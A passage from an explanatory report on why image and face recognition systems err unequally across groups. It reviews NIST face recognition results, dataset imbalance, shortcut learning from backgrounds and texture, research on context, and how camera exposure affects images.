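NIST did not try to establish causes, but the two errors arise in different ways. A false non-match can result from a single bad picture, for example one taken in poor light or while the person looked down, or from ageing between the two pictures. Good photography removes most of these errors. They were so rare on the application portraits that the team could hardly measure a difference between groups. Black people had the lowest rates on the mugshots, which photographers had taken to a standard designed for both dark and light skin. People born in Africa and the Caribbean had high rates on pictures that officials had taken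 in a hurry. Grother and colleagues attribute this contrast to image quality. They also warn that some groups' mugshots may have been taken further apart in time, which would raise those groups' rates for reasons unrelated to race.

A false match can happen even when both pictures are good, and the large gaps between groups appeared in high-quality portraits. The problem seems to be that the network separates faces less well within some groups. If it has learned few of the features that distinguish one Somali face from another, for example, a better camera will not help much.

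If a network crowds one group's faces together, it may also give higher scores to two pictures of the same person from that group. At a fixed threshold, that group would then have more false matches and fewer missed matches. This would explain the results for Black people in the mugshots. An earlier mugshot study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its partners had found the same combination for African Americans.

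Part of the contrast is arithmetic. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve and 3 pairs in 100,000 exceed the threshold. The threshold is then about four standard deviations above the average score. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only three above that group's average, and about 130 pairs in 100,000 exceed it, 43 times as many. For pairs of pictures of the same person, suppose the threshold wrongly rejects 1%. If a group's scores are one standard deviation lower, the software rejects about 9%, only nine times as many.

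Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but a given shift in scores multiplies a rare error more than a common one. A factor of 100 for false matches and 3 for missed ones therefore exaggerates the difference in the underlying scores. The ratios also do not show which error is more common. In verification, even 300 false matches in 100,000 is only 0.3%, while the less accurate algorithms missed more than 10% of true matches. A traveller at a passport gate is more likely to be inconvenienced by a missed match, but in a search of a large database the gap in false matches matters far more.

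### Differences between developers

For missed matches, the choice of algorithm mattered more than a person's demographic group. The miss rate ranged from below 0.5% for the best algorithm to above 10% for the worst, a wider range than the threefold difference between groups. More accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps between groups because they made fewer errors.

Gaps in false match rates were more persistent and appeared in most algorithms, but not all. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which is relevant to the role of training data. In database searches, algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the large gaps common in 2019 were avoidable. NEC's algorithm was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

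The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, welcomed the report as NIST's confirmation that the technology worked "far more effectively" across racial groups than the press had suggested. That is fair for the best algorithms, and as a correction to articles that quoted the 34.7% from Gender Shades as if it were an error rate for recognition. But it poorly describes the many algorithms in the test that had a hundredfold gap. Grother and colleagues declined to average over algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An operator normally uses one algorithm, and they advise operators to test that one on their own images. Their own tests used no surveillance footage or pictures from the internet, so they could not show how large the gaps would be for such images.

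The ranking of groups by error rate is not fixed. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, and one specialised in faces, could tell if two pictures showed the same person. On one of the two benchmarks, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that gave usable scores. For dedicated face recognition, the paper cites a later NIST report that still found large gaps across algorithms.

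## First explanation: the training data leave out people, places and conditions

When IBM, Microsoft and Face++ improved their gender classifiers in 2018, they credited much of the gain to broader training data. Their explanation is the simplest of the four. It holds that a model is accurate on the kinds of image that are common in its training set and unreliable on the rest, and that the widely used sets contain far more of some people, countries and conditions than of others. It applies to both objects and faces, and the remedy it suggests is to collect the missing pictures.

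### Why a low average error can neglect a group

Training reduces the average error over all the images in the set (strictly, a smooth stand-in for the error rate, but the arithmetic works the same way). If one group makes up 2% of the images and the model gets 30% of that group's images wrong, the group adds only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points to the average. If the model gets 5% of the other images wrong, they add 4.9 points, and the average error is 5.5%.

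Suppose an adjustment to the model would halve the small group's error to 15% but raise everyone else's from 5% to 5.4%. The average error would rise slightly, to about 5.6%, so training would tend not to make the adjustment. Because training counts every image equally, this can happen without anyone intending it.

A few hundred images of a group may also show too little of the variety within it for a model to do well on new ones, even if the model labels all its training images correctly. Large networks can often learn to do that, and the weighting then matters less.

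### What the object datasets contain

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 popular image collections a picture came from, using 1,000 images from each. If each collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should do little better than guessing. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its score was still rising as they added training images. With pictures cropped to show only a car, it still picked the right one of five collections 61% of the time. Among the car pictures, one collection favoured side views and ImageNet had many racing cars.

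They then trained classifiers to find cars using one collection and tested them on others. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. It averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. Some of that drop reflects how easy certain collections were. A classifier trained on Caltech-101, a set of tidy, centred objects, fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while one trained on the messier PASCAL set fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. For pictures of people, classifiers trained on ImageNet even did better on the other collections, because two of them were so easy.

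Torralba and Efros considered whether to blame the algorithms instead, since people also learn to see in a limited environment and cope well outside it. They answered that if the cars in a collection are all race cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. The programs they tested predate modern neural networks, which are much better at this kind of task. But *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), which repeated the game with large modern collections, points out that a more capable model may also be better at exploiting its dataset's peculiarities.

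Some large collections of training pictures draw heavily on a few countries. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, used web addresses and other clues to work out which countries the pictures in two such collections came from. Of the ImageNet pictures they could place, around 45% were from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They could place roughly 2 million of the 9 million or so pictures in Open Images. Of these, 32% were from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. The pictures they could not place may have a different mix, but it would have to be very different to bring China and India, the two most populous countries, near their share of the world's population.

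To test whether this mattered, the team asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own community that matched certain labels. Models trained on either collection were far less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail". Oddly, the researchers found that the bridegrooms' faces, rather than their clothes, most influenced the label. The shortage of Indian weddings in the training data is therefore a good explanation of why the model failed, but not of why the label was often "chain mail". Some of the labels also reflected American culture, so the Hyderabad helpers struggled to find anyone from their community to illustrate "infielder", a baseball position.

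### Household objects by income and country

The best-known test of this explanation for objects is *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook's AI research group. The study used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday belongings from 264 homes in 54 countries, which also lists each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers tested commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth model trained on public data, on photographs of 117 kinds of object. They counted a system as correct on a photograph if any of its first five answers was right.

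Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, a pattern that all six systems showed. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

DeVries and colleagues looked at the pictures and thought the systems failed for two reasons. Sometimes the object looked different. All the systems mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food, with answers such as "bread" and "cheese". In other cases the object looked ordinary but the setting was unfamiliar, as with a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They traced both problems to how researchers collect images. Location data for ImageNet and two other popular datasets showed few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Most collectors also start from a list of English words and search for pictures tagged with them.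 The team searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures.

The toothbrush example could equally support the second explanation, that models learn shortcuts, because a model that relied on the toothbrush alone would not need a bathroom in the picture. But a gap in the data may have allowed the shortcut to form, since the bathroom would have been a poor clue if the training set had shown toothbrushes in many kinds of room. The soap example is a clearer case of missing training examples.

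Part of the measured gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), a project that relabelled the collection, gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A program that answers "mat" correctly identifies the object but is marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues say this affects only a few categories, so it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

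The study also could not show that the training data caused the gap, because the companies keep that data private. Another possible cause is that poorer homes are darker, which would make the pictures harder for any model to classify. Missing data is still the most natural explanation, because the errors are consistently more common in pictures from places that are underrepresented in the public collections. But the researchers doubted that collecting more data would be enough, and thought that models would also have to get better at learning from few examples.

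### Faces from elsewhere

Most large public face datasets come from newspapers, Wikipedia and web searches, which show white people more often than others. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 86.2% of the people in Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, were lighter-skinned. In the US government's IJB-A set, 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Both sets were mainly for testing, so their imbalance can hide errors but does not cause them.

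Some of the most persuasive evidence about how training faces affect accuracy comes from comparing algorithms developed in different parts of the world. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used 13 algorithms submitted to a US government test in 2006. They combined the scores of the eight from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm, and those of the five from China, Japan and South Korea into one "East Asian" algorithm. Each combined algorithm compared about 3.4 million pairs of white faces and 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces, with one picture in each pair taken in studio light and the other in a place such as a corridor. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian one on East Asian faces.

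Both algorithms worked on the same photographs. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, or the camera had recorded them badly, both algorithms should have done worse on them. In 2019, NIST found that some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which fits the same pattern.

In a second, smaller experiment, however, both algorithms did better on white faces, though the gap was far larger for the Western one. This experiment used 80 pairs of young adults, with the same sex in each pair, and scored accuracy over all possible thresholds. Phillips and colleagues suggest that training data may explain this result too. All the developers had taken part in an earlier government exercise and had probably trained their algorithms on its faces, of which 70% were white and 22% East Asian. The East Asian algorithms would therefore have been trained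 on many white faces, while the Western ones were perhaps trained on few East Asian faces.

That remains a guess, because the developers had submitted finished programs without their code or training sets. A company's location can affect more than its data, because its engineers may also test and adjust the software on local customers until it works for them. The paper calls its account of the mechanism "tentative". Identity Week's *Fears over racial bias in face recognition systems* reports a later, firmer remark by Alice O'Toole, one of the paper's authors, that an algorithm will do better on a race that dominates its training set.

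Researchers can test this explanation directly by changing the training set and keeping everything else the same. Several teams have done this for face recognition by balancing the groups. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, did something similar for face detection. They labelled 16,256 images, about 71% of them of white people, and trained a detector repeatedly, leaving out a different group each time. They kept the number of training images the same, and the test images were about equally difficult for every group. The table gives the share of faces that each version detected.

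| Left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving out Black faces made the detector two or three points worse at finding them, as the explanation predicts. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces had no such effect. The detector did worse on White faces than on either of those groups, even though White faces were by far the most numerous in training. It found Black faces least often even when they were in the training set, which suggests that something besides their absence contributed to the errors.

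These differences are modest and averaged over three training runs, and one person assigned all the labels. Detection is also easier than recognition. A detector only needs to learn what faces have in common, which it can learn largely from any group, while a recognition system has to learn what distinguishes one face from another. Missing data could therefore matter much more for recognition.

### LeCun and Gebru on whether the bias is in the data

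In June 2020 two prominent researchers argued on Twitter about how far this explanation goes. The argument began with PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a heavily pixelated face into a sharp one that would look the same if pixelated again. Many different faces meet that condition. On 20 June a user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. According to the news site Synced (2020), one academic tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI.

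Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because it relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, answered that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias", and pointed to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* quotes the tutorial's main message: "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". Engineers also had to consider society, and how people use the technology against marginalised groups.

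LeCun then said he had never meant that data was the only cause. In tweets collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he listed four others: the design of the features, the architecture of the model, the objective it minimises and how people deploy it. But he held that data had become the main one. Engineers used to design the features a program looked for by hand, and could build in their own assumptions, whereas a modern network learns its features from the images. He thought the most efficient remedy was to make each category appear equally often during training.

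Other researchers objected that this remedy is itself a choice about the algorithm. In the earlier example, a developer could count each image from the 2% group 49 times, so that the two groups carry equal weight. Adding 48 copies of each image to the dataset has the same effect as multiplying its error by 49 in the training objective, so it makes little sense to call one a repair to the data and the other a repair to the algorithm. With equal weights, halving the small group's error would cut the average error by 7.5 points instead of 0.3. But neither method adds new faces, which requires collecting more data.

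Charles Isbell, another computer scientist, had a different objection, that blaming the data takes responsibility away from the people who design the system. LeCun was probably right about why PULSE produced a white face, and an analysis of part of the training set did find far more white people than Black women. But its designers also chose to have the program present one sharp face, with no sign that thousands of others would fit the same pixels. A version trained on a perfectly balanced set would still invent a face, and a police officer who used it on a blurred security picture could still search for the wrong person.

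LeCun and Gebru never settled the question. LeCun ended a thread of 17 tweets by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion, which many readers found condescending towards an expert on the subject, and Gebru withdrew. They disagreed less about the causes of errors than about what "bias" should cover. Data is a strong candidate for the main cause of unequal error rates, but if "bias" also includes the harm a system does in use, better data can address only part of it.

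### FHIBE, a dataset built with consent

Collecting the missing pictures raises a problem of consent, because most large image collections include people who never agreed to take part. Sony's AI division built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to avoid this. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone pictured gave informed consent, can withdraw it at any time, and was paid, with a median payment of 12 times the local minimum wage. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records the lighting, weather, camera and pose.

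About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. In COCO, a widely used collection of web images, the estimated shares are 3% and 11%.

FHIBE is for testing models, so it can reveal a gap in someone's training data but cannot fill it. Images like these are too expensive to collect at the scale training needs. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept about a third of them. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 an image, a training set the size of ImageNet's would cost nearly $14 million, and many models now train on far larger sets.

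When Sony AI announced the dataset in *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), it took the same view as LeCun in his first tweet, that bias starts with the data. The paper's results are more mixed. Across eight tasks, from finding faces to matching them, models tended to do best on people who were young, lighter-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, darker-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied by model. One face detector did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while another did best on a group of women with African ancestry. Xiang and colleagues attribute the gaps to both under-representation and effects specific to each model and task.

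Xiang and colleagues used the detailed labels to trace some of the gaps to specific attributes. Three face verification models were less accurate for women, which the team attributed to the greater variety of women's hairstyles. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy*, had already found that the gap between men and women largely disappears if the test pictures are balanced for how much hair covers the face. One face detector did worse on men partly because more of them were bald. In these cases the relevant attribute was narrower than the demographic group, so a developer who simply added more women to the training set might miss it. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the verification models cope with different hairstyles instead.

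They also got opposite results from FHIBE and FACET, an older test set, when they tested whether detectors find lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people more reliably. For one detector, the difference depended on how much of the body was visible. In pictures that showed most of it, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

FHIBE also has gaps. Dividing its images by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and models scored higher on FHIBE than on pictures from the web on many tasks. FHIBE covers many more kinds of people than older collections, but it has fewer of the awkward angles and partly hidden bodies that a street camera would record.

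## Second explanation: models learn the background and texture instead of the object

According to the second explanation, training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, and in most photographs the background and surface texture predict it quite well. If a model has learned such a shortcut, adding more photographs of the same kind may not help, because the shortcut works on those too and the model will keep using it.

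Cows are the usual example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to Clarifai, a commercial service. For cows on an alpine pasture, its top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A few pictures are weak evidence, but several teams have since measured the effect.

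### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known shortcut, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

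A rule could ignore the bird and label an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It would be right 95% of the time on the training images and on held-out images with the same mix, but always wrong on the mismatched birds. On a test where each kind of bird appears equally often on each background, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

Ten times as many images with the same mix would leave all three figures unchanged. Making the two labels equally common, the remedy LeCun favoured, would not help, because 95% of the birds with each label would still have the expected background. But a model does not have to use this rule. The bird is in every picture, so a model that based its answer only on the bird could in principle score 100%.

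Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, which labelled every training image correctly after ordinary training. On new images it averaged 97.3%, weighted by the training mix, but scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the team stopped training after a single pass through the images, the average was 93.8% and the worst group's score was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule that used only the background would score. The network probably learned the background first and memorised many of the exceptions later, which gave it a perfect training score but helped much less with new birds.

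### Training on the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, the smooth stand-in for the error rate. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst. If L_g is the average loss on group g, the aim is:

minimise the largest of L_1, L_2, …, L_m

The background rule has an average error of 5% but an error of 100% in its worst group, the highest possible. A model that gets 8% wrong in every group has a slightly higher average error but a far lower worst-group error.

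The method had a limited effect by itself. Once a large network has memorised its training set, the loss is near zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve. The team also had to stop the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large parameter values or by ending training early. The table shows accuracy on new images after the team had tuned each method. The second task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training images.

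| Training method | Birds: average | Birds: worst group | Hair: average | Hair: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Each group sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Worst group | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain came from sampling each combination of label and background equally often. This gives rare images more weight, as the usual remedy for rare labels does, so the first two explanations overlap. Reweighting the data can remedy this kind of shortcut, but only if someone knows which images need more weight.

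Both methods need a group label on every training image, so developers must know which shortcuts to label, which is difficult. Approximate groups can be good enough. For the hair task, the team replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the worst group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the exact groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. But nobody could list every shortcut in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The team also tuned its methods on a balanced set of bird images, which a developer with only skewed data would not have.

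### Animals at new camera locations

Biologists fix camera traps in one place, and heat or movement triggers them to take pictures. The background at each location hardly changes, so a classifier can easily come to depend on it. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region with a similar mix of species.

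| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the images removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors. But even with cropped images, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, so the background around the object cannot be the whole cause. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and the angle and vegetation also varied.

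The team also trained models on a quarter, half and all of the available images from each training location. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0% with the first doubling, but only to 83.4% with the second. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap.

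The change of place hurt the models' ability to find an animal in the picture much less than their ability to name it. The detectors' score fell from about 77 out of 100 to about 71, and the gap nearly closed when they could use several frames in a row. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, where there may also be unfamiliar species. To address this, they use a general detector to find the animals first, and then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region.

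### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Pasting leaves rough edges that could themselves cause errors, so the researchers compared two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from pictures of the same class and one with backgrounds from a randomly chosen class. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on the first set and 76.3% on the second. The six-point difference is a fair measure of how much the wrong background reduced its accuracy. Models that the team trained only on the nine classes lost between 13 and 22 points.

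Models trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, were right 40% to 50% of the time on new images, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers also estimated that, for about 35% of photographs, an ordinary model needed the background to classify the image correctly.

They then varied the size of the training set sixteenfold. Accuracy rose with more images, but the gap between the two kinds of background stayed almost the same. This is direct evidence that more data of the same kind does not remove the shortcut, but not that it strengthens it. Training on images with random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

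Models with higher ImageNet scores were better at extracting clues from backgrounds, but wrong backgrounds misled them less. This finding fits the explanation less well. Models trained on all of ImageNet also lost less accuracy from a wrong background than those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's larger size nor its finer categories fully explained that advantage.

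### Texture against shape

A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories and showed them to four networks trained on ImageNet and to people, who saw each one for 0.3 seconds.

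Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. These percentages show which clue the networks favoured when the two conflicted, but not how often texture causes errors in real photographs, because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, and combinations such as a cat with elephant skin don't occur in real life.

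A network can do fairly well on ImageNet while learning little about shape. One test used a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of most objects. The right label was still among its first five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet50.

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not prevent it from learning shape. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion they tried, except blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%, slightly above the original.

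### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed realistic 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain-coloured background. An ImageNet classifier was right on 83.2% of ordinary views. When they rotated and moved the objects at random, it was right on 3.1% of the images for the median object. For some objects, a turn of about ten degrees from a view the classifier got right was enough to change its answer.

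The 3.1% figure exaggerates the practical problem because random placement makes some objects tiny and puts others very close to the camera. But people could easily recognize many of the views the classifier misread, and it also mislabelled real photographs of vehicles lying on their sides. It did far better on balls, which look much the same from every side.

Missing data could explain these failures just as well as a shortcut can, since few web photographs show an overturned bus. Alcorn and colleagues tried adding misread views of the 30 objects to the training set, but this helped little with other objects of the same classes. The network seems to have learned how particular views look rather than the three-dimensional shape that connects them. They also offer the Williston crash as a possible example of an unusual view, though the view may not have affected the software.

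### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that the data alone does not determine which shortcut a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models with the same design on the same data and varied only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The models had almost equal scores on held-out data, but their results differed on images and records chosen to test them under changed conditions or on particular groups. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

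They separate two ways in which a model can come to depend on the wrong feature. In the first, the shortcut predicts the training labels so well that a model must use it to get the best score. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink recorded the doctor's judgement, perhaps based on information that was not in the photograph, so a model that didn't use it would have scored lower. All well-trained models would then share the defect.

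The other, called underspecification, is that many different solutions score equally well, as when a set of equations has more unknowns than equations. Training then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Waterbirds partly fits both descriptions. The bird alone should be enough to determine the label, but among the three tuned methods, ordinary training had the lowest score on the worst group and the highest average.

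In the second case, the models have the same held-out score, so a developer cannot use it to pick the sounder one. Even if one model passes a test under changed conditions, the next model trained the same way may fail it, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that matters in use.

### Newer models

Most of the classifiers in these experiments date from 2012 to 2019 and were trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The more recent *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 models, including vision-language models, by pasting ImageNet objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every model became less accurate as the background became less related, with a total drop of about 9 to 19 points. The vision-language model CLIP followed the same trend, so learning from text as well as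 images had not removed its dependence on background. However, some individual backgrounds, mostly scenes with buildings or rooms, made recognition easier the less they were related to the object.

The study also examined a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches, processes each one and combines the results. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the right object but the final answer was still wrong. These errors don't quite fit the explanation that models learn the background instead of the object, because the model had learned both and combined them badly. A simple rule for reconsidering close decisions raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although the researchers chose the rule using the same images on which they measured the gain.

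### Is context a mistake?

The main reply to this explanation is that context is real evidence. A grey shape beside a keyboard probably is a computer mouse. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to researchers who dismiss every frequent pairing of object and background as "spurious". But they also give the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

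The researchers tested whether a system can benefit from context without being misled by it. A detector finds the likely objects, and the classifier labels both the cropped object and the whole picture. The system then keeps the label with the higher confidence, after adjusting for how clearly the detector found an object. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and ObjectNet is a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations.

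| Model | Test images | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt | ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SigLIP2 | ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

SigLIP2 lost five points on ordinary photographs when the background was removed, which supports the reply that context helps. But ConvNeXt did far better without the background on the difficult sets, as the critics of context would expect. The combined system was much worse than the better of the other two only for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, and it was always the best for SigLIP2.

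Some of these gains have other causes. Averaging two predictions or choosing between them usually helps a little, whatever they are based on. Cropping also makes the object larger. When the researchers cut off the edges of each picture without looking for the object, ConvNeXt's score on ObjectNet rose to 37.5%, almost as much as with the detector. With the same crop, the score on ImageNet-A was only 13.8%, so finding the object did matter there.

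How useful the background is depends on the task. Removing it made models worse at naming species of fungi, many of which grow only in certain surroundings. But removing it helped on an artificial set of dog pictures, where each breed has one type of background in training and a different one in the test. A ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole pictures, 94.3% on the dog alone and 83.0% with the two combined, so some of the misleading background still affected the combined result. Janouskova and colleagues are right that background can be useful, but an ordinary classifier has no reliable way to detect when it is misleading.

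### Missed objects in unfamiliar scenes

A car or security camera also has to find objects before it can classify them. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors on everyday objects pasted into natural scenes. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly failed to report the object at all and seldom mistook it for something else. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, because for many of them the detector had not proposed any region that covered the object properly.

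The researchers scored how well each object fits each scene by comparing how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden. Detectors did best near the middle of this scale, although they should do best at the top if context were simply helpful evidence. The same happened with unaltered photographs, so pasting was not the cause. Compared with the middle fifth of objects, the accuracy score was 23% to 35% lower for those that fitted their scene least and 6% to 14% lower for those that fitted it best.

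Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes, such as an object's size, lighting and position, and miss objects that meet only some of them. Clutter may be a simpler explanation for the dip in unaltered photographs, since places where many objects belong, such as kitchens, tend to be cluttered.

They then retrained one of the detectors with about 11,000 images in which they had changed an object's background, size, angle or position, equal to about 9% of the original training set. On unaltered photographs, the retrained versions missed 9% to 21% fewer objects and had slightly higher accuracy scores. The retrained versions also produced 22% to 36% more detections in total, and some of the extra ones were presumably false alarms.

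## Third explanation: light and the camera remove information before the model sees the image

Some pictures don't show the object clearly enough. If a face comes out almost black, or a truck disappears into glare, even a perfectly trained model has little to work with. Missing data and shortcuts are faults of training, and blaming either one assumes that the picture is clear enough. People who favour the third explanation would start by improving the lighting or the camera.

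### How a camera turns light into numbers

A surface reflects a fraction of the light that falls on it, and that fraction is called its reflectance. Some of the reflected light passes through the lens to the sensor. Three camera settings control the picture's brightness, and each has a side effect. A wider lens opening (aperture) lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A slower shutter collects light for longer but blurs anything that moves. A higher ISO setting amplifies the signal but may add noise.

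The sensor converts the light at each pixel into an electrical signal, up to a maximum. Everything brighter comes out as the same white, and everything too faint to register comes out as the same black. Photographers call this clipping, and it can hide much of the road from a car's camera that faces a low sun, as in some of the Tesla crashes. The camera's software then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and rounds each value to one of 256 levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It usually compresses the file afterwards, which can remove faint detail. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that the sensor's original signal limits what any of this processing can achieve.

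Most cameras can choose the exposure automatically. A simple method is to adjust the exposure until the image's average brightness is medium. A bright window or sky behind a person raises the average, so the camera reduces the exposure and the person comes out darker.

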